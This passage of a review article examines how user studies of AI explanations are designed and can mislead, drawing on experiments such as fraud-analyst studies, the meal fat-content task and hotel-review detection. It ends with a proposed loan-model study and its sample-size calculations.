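Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that an implausible explanation may still be faithful. Their classifier was simulated, so there was no real model for either set of boxes to be faithful to. But the result suggests that if a bank switched to a more faithful explanation tool, its staff could lose confidence in an unchanged model.

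### Giving non-experts the missing knowledge

People who know little about a subject avoid some of these biases, but they also get less from explanations. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

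For each of 32 predictions, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no explanation or one of four kinds: the overall importance of each input, each input's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or changes that would have altered the prediction. The researchers tested whether explanations helped people understand the model better, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong.

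The effects differed greatly between the tasks. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an extended version with three experiments, reports that many of the explanations achieved none of the three goals when people knew little about the subject. When people knew more, explanations that show each input's contribution, as SHAP and LIME do, achieved more of the goals than the other kinds, even for a complex model.

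This result is discouraging for data scientists who explain models in fields they don't know. But most people who feel familiar with crime are not experts in it, and the two tasks differed in many other ways, including their data and models. So although the comparisons between explanations within each task were randomised, the comparison between tasks can't show that knowledge caused the difference.

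In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) had non-experts invest in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend money to each other, with advice from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. They also gave some participants access to knowledge obtained from experts, such as why a particular factor matters to a loan. These participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but they did not invest better overall.

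Dikmen's doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. The 60 participants were in three groups: one saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, one saw it inside the assistant, and one did not see it. The thesis also reports that people relied less on wrong advice when they had the domain knowledge, but it says that the knowledge improved performance and had only a limited effect on how they perceived the AI. The finding about wrong advice is therefore the safest to use. It suggests that a loan officer's notes beside the SHAP chart could help a data scientist at a bank judge the advice, though not check the chart.

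An explanation can also teach the subject directly. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, returned to the Kannada digits and changed how software chose the three example images. The usual method picks training images that the network treats as similar to the one in question. Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS) instead picks typical examples of the digit that the network named. It builds a prototype by taking the median of each pixel over all training images of that digit. It then ranks images by

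Σᵢ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

N is a training image, P is the prototype, and each Mᵢ is a mask that keeps only a region that LIME and a related global method identified as important for that digit. The three images with the lowest totals become the explanation. If the network misclassifies a 7 as a 6, the reader sees three typical 6s and can notice that the 7 doesn't resemble them.

In a study with 98 people, half of the 36 classifications were wrong:

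| | Usual neighbours | FGNS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong classifications as correct (1–5, lower is better) | 2.83 | **2.49** |
| Rating of right classifications as correct (1–5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements of the network's answers | 65% | **70%** |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | **12.9** |

FGNS helped people find errors without making them doubt correct answers. It did not significantly change how helpful they found the explanations, how much they trusted the system or how satisfied they were, so a study that measured only reported insight would have missed the improvement.

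However, better error detection here does not show that the explanation is more faithful. The ranking formula does not use the image that the network classified. That image affects the explanation only through the digit the network predicted, and perhaps through which candidates the software considers. The examples therefore mostly show what that digit normally looks like, and little about why the network misread this particular image. Ford and Keane found that the FGNS examples were closer to the prototype than the usual neighbours but further from the image in question. FGNS seems to work by giving people some of the domain knowledge they lacked.

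The most useful explanation may also depend on what a reader knows about the specific question. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants rated their familiarity with each problem before they saw the AI's answer. Reasoning traces and summaries seemed most helpful for familiar problems, while arguments for both sides worked best when people were not confident they could solve the problem. These comparisons are based on few answers.

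### Why expert approval cannot validate an explanation

Researchers often ask experts to judge explanations. For example, *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) had experts rate AI-generated arguments for a diagnosis on how comprehensible, plausible and complete they were. Most said they wouldn't use similar explanations with a colleague. These answers help show whether the arguments suit clinicians, but not whether they are faithful to the model.

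The problem is most serious when a model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for the wrong reason. For example, 60 of 100 models that detect pneumonia might use the lungs, while the other 40 use a label that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of the image. The label predicts pneumonia because that hospital treats the sickest patients. One explanation tool might be perfectly faithful, while another outlines the lungs regardless of what the model uses. If doctors approve the heatmaps that highlight the lungs, they will approve 60% of the faithful tool's heatmaps and 100% of the other's, so choosing a tool by expert approval would mean choosing the one that hides all 40 shortcuts.

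Supporters of expert review could reply that real tools have no medical knowledge, so an unfaithful heatmap would rarely highlight the lungs. The argument is good when that is true. Suppose a tool explains the same mixture of models and half of its heatmaps are faithful. Out of 100 heatmaps, 30 are faithful and highlight the lungs, and 20 are faithful and highlight the label. If only 10% of the 50 unfaithful heatmaps highlight the lungs, doctors approve 30 faithful heatmaps and 5 unfaithful ones. An approved heatmap then has an 86% chance of being faithful, up from 50% before review.

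If 90% of the unfaithful heatmaps highlight the lungs, the result reverses. Doctors approve 30 faithful heatmaps and 45 unfaithful ones, so an approved heatmap has only a 40% chance of being faithful. They reject 20 faithful heatmaps and 5 unfaithful ones, so a rejected heatmap has an 80% chance. In general, approval is evidence of faithfulness only if

s > u

where s is the share of faithful explanations that look sensible and u is the share of unfaithful ones that do. The first number depends on how many models reason sensibly, which is usually what the bank or hospital wants the explanations to reveal. The second depends on the tool, and it can be high, as it probably is for guided backpropagation and for language models' written reasons. An expert looking at a heatmap can't see either number.

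The oil-pump expert's approval of MAME's clusters has the same weakness, and adding more experts would not remove it. Experts with the same knowledge will probably approve the same false explanations.

### What experts can contribute

Domain experts become much more useful once someone has separately established that an explanation is faithful. For example, a data scientist can cover a label in the corner of an X-ray and run the model again. If the prediction changes, the model uses the label, however odd that seems. A doctor can then say that the label has no place in a diagnosis. The data scientist may suspect this but can't always judge, especially when the input is less obvious, such as a faint shadow near the collarbone.

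Han and colleagues' results contain some evidence of this benefit. When an X-ray heatmap had a high F-score but highlighted an irrelevant area, doctors rated the model 0.81 points lower than students did. The difference just missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.0019), but it is in the direction we would expect if doctors could recognise a bad model and students could not. The stated accuracy of 97% did not alone determine the ratings, and it shouldn't have, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be very accurate on images from the same hospitals as its training data.

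Explanations that contradict experts may also be the most useful to them. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand each one over to an AI. Experts who first saw an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, and they handed over tasks more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own. An organisation that kept only the explanations its experts agreed with would lose most of this benefit.

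Experts' judgement of a model also depends on what they see first. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), every participant saw an image classifier make the same number of errors, either early or late. Experts who saw the errors early trusted the classifier less throughout, while those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went along. The order did not affect novices, but according to Ford and Keane's summary they overestimated the classifier's accuracy despite seeing it fail repeatedly. Expert reviews should therefore present cases in a different random order to each reviewer.

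A model may be right even when an expert objects to a faithful explanation of it, because it may have found a real pattern that the field has missed. But experts often know where to look for the cause of an odd pattern. In the missed-payments example, a loan officer may remember interviews that explain it. If nobody wrote those interviews down, the data scientist could not learn of them from the records.

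## How the task and the comparison group change the result

Most user studies of explanations differ in their participants, explanations, tasks and comparison groups, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. A few researchers have kept the explanations much the same and changed the rest of the design, and some conclusions reversed.

### Guessing the AI's answer or making the decision

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers 24 photographs of meals and help from an AI that estimated the meals' fat content. In the first experiment, a prediction test, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed whether the AI would put it above a stated percentage. In the second, 102 people decided whether the meal's fat content was above that percentage, most of them with the AI's answer as advice.

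Everyone who got explanations saw two kinds. One showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that it had recognised. The AI was a simulation that made errors on six of the 24 meals, such as mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the AI with similar meals more | 58% | 35% |
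| Preferred the AI with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: similar meals | 40% | **63%** |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preference depended on the task. Those who guessed the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while those who made the decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But the people making decisions caught the AI's mistakes significantly more often when they saw similar meals. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind of explanation.

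Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People have to study an AI to predict it, but they can judge a meal by looking at it and may barely read the explanation. In a third study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, like the people in the prediction test. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so the evidence is weak. If talking does have this effect, it would also apply to Baghele's bank staff, who talked as they worked.

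It is less clear how much the explanations helped. Deciders were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers and 74% with its answers and explanations. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored about 75%. The significance test for the six-point gain from adding explanations also appears to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the gain would probably not be significant. However, the researchers report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

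The experiments show that the explanation that scores best on a prediction test can differ from the one people would choose for their actual work. They can't show which explanation was more faithful, because the AI was simulated.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, using real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's random forest gives each transaction a risk score, and analysts review the transactions whose scores fall in the uncertain middle range. The analysts first reviewed transactions without the score, then with it, and finally with the score and an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which follows a transaction's path through each decision tree. Each explanation listed six inputs and showed whether they raised or lowered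 the risk.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and tools, but made it more like the analysts' real work:

- **Fraud rate.** Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent. The second used the real rate of 15%.
- **Choices.** Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work, instead of having to approve or reject it.
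- **Scoring.** The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, not the percentage of correct ones.
- **Comparison groups.** Some transactions came with fake explanations that listed random inputs or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- **Size.** Analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each condition, up from 200 or 300.

| Shown with the transaction | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
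|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **62.0%** | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | **8.9%** | **51.3** |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | **83.2%** | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random inputs | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the risk score lowered accuracy by 11 points, and explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. In the second, the score raised accuracy by nearly six points, and explanations made analysts slower without improving accuracy further. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study's gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, reported that it was not. They had planned their sample to detect differences of 15 points, and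 the gains were between five and nine.

The artificial fraud rate probably explains part of the reversal. In the first study, the analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the transactions, although half were fraudulent. The analysts may have expected the lower fraud rate they were used to, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

The fraud rate also affects what accuracy means. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. The revenue measure gives a more sensible answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300 in the long run, while blocking a legitimate one costs $80. They divide the total cost by the possible revenue, which is $400 for each legitimate $100 order because customers come back. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the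 same average value, approving everything would lose

(0.15 × 300) / (0.85 × 400) ≈ 13%

of the possible revenue, which is worse than the analysts did in any condition.

Much of the time saved by the risk score also depends on the researchers' assumption that passing a transaction to a senior colleague adds ten minutes. With the score, analysts did this for 2.2% of transactions instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per transaction.

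The fake explanations, which showed random or irrelevant inputs, are the most informative addition. Analysts performed about as well with them as with real explanations, even though they could tell the difference. They gave their decisions the top confidence rating 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, and were less confident with the fakes. Revenue loss was also highest with LIME, though the differences were not significant. One analyst said in an interview that they stopped using explanations that didn't make sense to them, while another checked each one against the data.

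Both studies had only three analysts, so they provide little evidence about how other analysts would respond. In the second, the analysts also saw SHAP before the other tools and the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, they can't tell which change reversed the results. But with 500 transactions per condition, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about five points, so a gain from SHAP as large as the nine points in the first study is unlikely.

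Neither team measured faithfulness. In the first study, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5% of their listed inputs on average, yet analysts' accuracy with the two tools differed by only two points. Together with the results for the fake explanations, this suggests that analysts' decisions depended little on which inputs the explanations named.

### What the explanation adds to the prediction

The result of the second fraud study also depends on the comparison group. With SHAP, analysts were 5.3 points more accurate than with only the transaction, but 0.3 points less accurate than with the risk score alone and 0.8 points less accurate than with random inputs. The 5.3-point gain came from the risk score, so reporting only the first comparison would have wrongly attributed it to SHAP.

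In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a system that combined a model's prediction with SHAP than with no system. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that none of them saw the prediction without SHAP, so the experiment can't show that SHAP helped. Paterakis and colleagues describe research that did compare AI help with and without explanations. People working with an AI did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on a display of the AI's confidence.

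Even a comparison group that sees the prediction without an explanation may not be enough to show that information about the model helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with no explanation, highlighting words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals overlap, and most of the benefit may have come from something other than information about the model, such as closer reading.

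### How much an ideal reader could gain

If an explanation produces only a small gain, people may have used it badly, or there may have been little left to gain. Guo and colleagues distinguish these cases by calculating how well an ideal reader would do. This reader knows how often each outcome occurs with each piece of information, and always makes the choice with the highest expected score. Their approach compares two quantities:

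possible gain = ideal reader's score with the case information − ideal reader's score without it

actual gain = people's score with the explanation − people's score without it

Suppose half of a bank's applicants default. An ideal reader who knows only this is right 50% of the time, and one who also has the application data is right 80% of the time, so the possible gain is 30 points. If loan officers are right 70% of the time with the model's prediction and 73% with an explanation as well, the explanation adds only 3 points, but that is nearly a third of the 10 points they could still have gained.

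The possible gain depends on the information in the case, not on the explanation. Software computes an explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so an ideal reader who already has both learns nothing more from it. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract everything from the data themselves. Guo and colleagues separately calculate how much the ideal reader could learn from the explanation alone.

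This approach helps explain conflicting results. In the hotel-review experiment, people's own judgements captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations had plenty of room to help. In another experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Those explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements captured. The researchers could have anticipated this by running a pilot study without explanations.

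An unfaithful explanation can score well on this measure. If the task is to predict which applicants will default, for example, a false explanation can help by drawing attention to useful facts. Researchers can avoid this by setting a task whose answer is a fact about the model. Guo and colleagues did so with two small language models, only one of which had been trained on toxic comments. The task was to tell which model had produced a text, using descriptions of patterns inside the model. One or two descriptions did not help, but five raised accuracy by 4 points. An ideal reader would have needed only three to get nearly all the available benefit. However, a language model made the judgements instead of human participants.

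A bank could use the same method to test whether explanations reveal what its model uses. Suppose participants have to say whether a model uses income or savings, and both are equally likely, so guessing would score 50%. If the explanation tool names the right input 80% of the time, an ideal participant scores 80%, and people who score 60% have achieved a third of the possible improvement over guessing. The explanation can add to the case information here because the tool has queried the model and the participants have not. But a tool that always names income adds nothing, even if its charts are convincing.

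These calculations require a clearly defined task. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that concluded people had used AI advice or similar information badly. Only ten gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. For example, someone deciding whether to book a flight needs to know how likely a delay is and how the researchers will score a wrong choice. Without this, a participant may be solving a different problem from the one the researchers intended.

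In a later experiment, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the idea of the ideal reader to design a better explanation. In the experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first on their own and then with an AI's prediction. Seeing only the prediction reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points, and adding a SHAP chart gave almost the same reduction, 5.88. When the chart also highlighted inputs that gave the AI information people had missed, the reduction was 6.94.

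The researchers made this improvement likely by disguising two inputs as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that only the AI could make much use of them. With a second AI that did not use those inputs, the highlighted chart reduced the error by 5.31 points, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays. So the same design can help with one model and not another.

### A better loan study

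None of these experiments tested whether data scientists can tell a faithful explanation from a false one. The savings surrogate suggests a way to test this. It matches about 90% of the bank's decisions, although the model uses only income. A reader who believed a false chart that credits savings would therefore predict about 90% of decisions correctly on ordinary cases, but only 50% on cases where researchers drew income and savings independently. A reader who believed the true chart would predict every decision correctly in both sets.

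More generally, someone who believes the false chart scores

1 − c

where c is the share of test cases in which income and savings point to different decisions. With ordinary cases c is about 0.1, and with independent inputs it is 0.5. If the test contains only conflicting cases, c is 1 and the score is zero. So the choice of test cases alone determines whether the false chart seems to give people a great deal of insight or none.

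The study also has to separate faithfulness from plausibility. This is hard because a faithful chart of a sensible model is usually plausible. One solution is to change the names of the inputs but keep the numbers and the model's rule the same. In one version, the input that the model uses is called "income", and a correlated input that it doesn't use is called "arrival day", the day of the month the application arrived. In the other version, the names are swapped. A chart that shows income as the important input is plausible in both versions but faithful only in the first.

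The researchers would randomly assign data scientists without lending experience to six groups, two of which see no chart. The table gives expected scores on ordinary cases and then on independent ones, for participants who believe the chart and for those who ignore it and assume the model uses income.

| Model uses | Chart credits | Type of explanation | Believes the chart | Assumes income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
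| Income | Income | Faithful, plausible | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Income | Arrival day | False, implausible | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Income | No chart | – | – | 100%, 100% |
| Arrival day | Income | False, plausible | 90%, 50% | 90%, 50% |
| Arrival day | Arrival day | Faithful, implausible | 100%, 100% | 90%, 50% |
| Arrival day | No chart | – | – | 90%, 50% |

The table shows why researchers can't use plausible charts alone to test whether people learn from a faithful one. On independent cases, people with the faithful plausible chart should score 50 points higher than people with the false plausible one even if nobody looks at either chart, because both groups would assume that lenders care about income. To test for learning, the researchers have to compare people who see a chart that correctly credits "arrival day" with people who work with the same model but see no chart.

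Participants would first study practice cases with the model's decisions. Both inputs should point to the same decision in every case, since otherwise people could work out the rule without the chart. Participants would then rate how satisfied they were with the explanation and how well they understood the model, and say whether the bank should use the model. The prediction test would come last, because Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that it makes people study explanations more closely. The researchers would remove the chart during the test so that it could not give away the answer.

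The test might contain 20 ordinary cases and 20 with independent inputs. On the independent cases, someone who believes the wrong chart and someone who guesses at random both score about 50%. The researchers can tell them apart by scoring the conflicting cases separately, because the person who believes the chart gets nearly all of those wrong, while the person who guesses gets about half right.

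Some real applicants have a high income and low savings, although independent inputs may also produce unrealistic applicants. A real model may behave erratically on artificial cases, so to test one, the researchers could take conflicting cases from the bank's own records.

### How many participants the study needs

The number of participants depends on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. Statisticians usually measure this as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

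n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people, plus one or two when the groups are small. A difference of half a standard deviation therefore needs about 64 people per group. With ten per group, as in the study of MAME, an experiment reliably detects only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations. MAME's advantage was large enough to show up anyway, but a failure to find a difference with groups of that size would mean very little.

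Six groups of 64 would require 384 data scientists, almost twice as many as the 197 in Kaur and colleagues' survey. By combining groups, the researchers could use 32 people in each, or 192 in total, and compare the 64 who saw a faithful chart with the 64 who saw a false one. That would be too few people to test whether faithfulness matters more when charts are plausible. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the effects of faithfulness for plausible and implausible charts, they would need about 126 people in each of the four groups with charts.

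Well-chosen test cases also reduce the number of people needed. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. On ordinary cases, people shown a faithful chart can outscore people shown a false one by at most 10 points, or half a standard deviation, so the study needs 64 people per group even if everyone believes their chart. On independent cases, the gap can reach 50 points. If only two in five people believe their chart and the rest answer alike in both groups, the gap is still 20 points, and 17 people per group are enough.

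Asking each person more questions makes individual scores more precise, but it can't replace testing more people. A study with three analysts has a sample size of three, even if they review 500 transactions.

### Design choices that can mislead

| Design choice | Bias it introduces | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people who have a prediction and an explanation with people who have neither | The explanation gets credit for the prediction | Add a group that sees only the prediction |
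| Comparing a real explanation only with no explanation | Any effect of closer attention looks like information about the model | Add a group that sees a random explanation |
| Using only ordinary test cases | A false explanation that names a correlated input looks accurate | Add cases where the inputs conflict, and score them separately |
| Using only plausible explanations | Prior knowledge looks like learning from the explanation | Include faithful explanations that look implausible |
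| Testing only predictions of the model's output | People may study explanations more closely than they would at work | Also test a real decision, before the prediction test |
| Relying on preference or confidence | People may favour explanations that don't help them | Measure performance as well |
| Changing the real mix of cases or ignoring the cost of errors | Help and harm can appear reversed | Use real rates and costs, and tell participants what they are |
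| Showing every participant the conditions in the same order | Practice and fatigue look like effects of the explanation | Assign people to separate groups or randomise the order |
| Treating each answer as a separate participant | Chance differences look significant | Allow for answers that come from the same person |
| Using about ten people per group | Moderate effects go unnoticed | Plan for about 64 per group to detect half a standard deviation |
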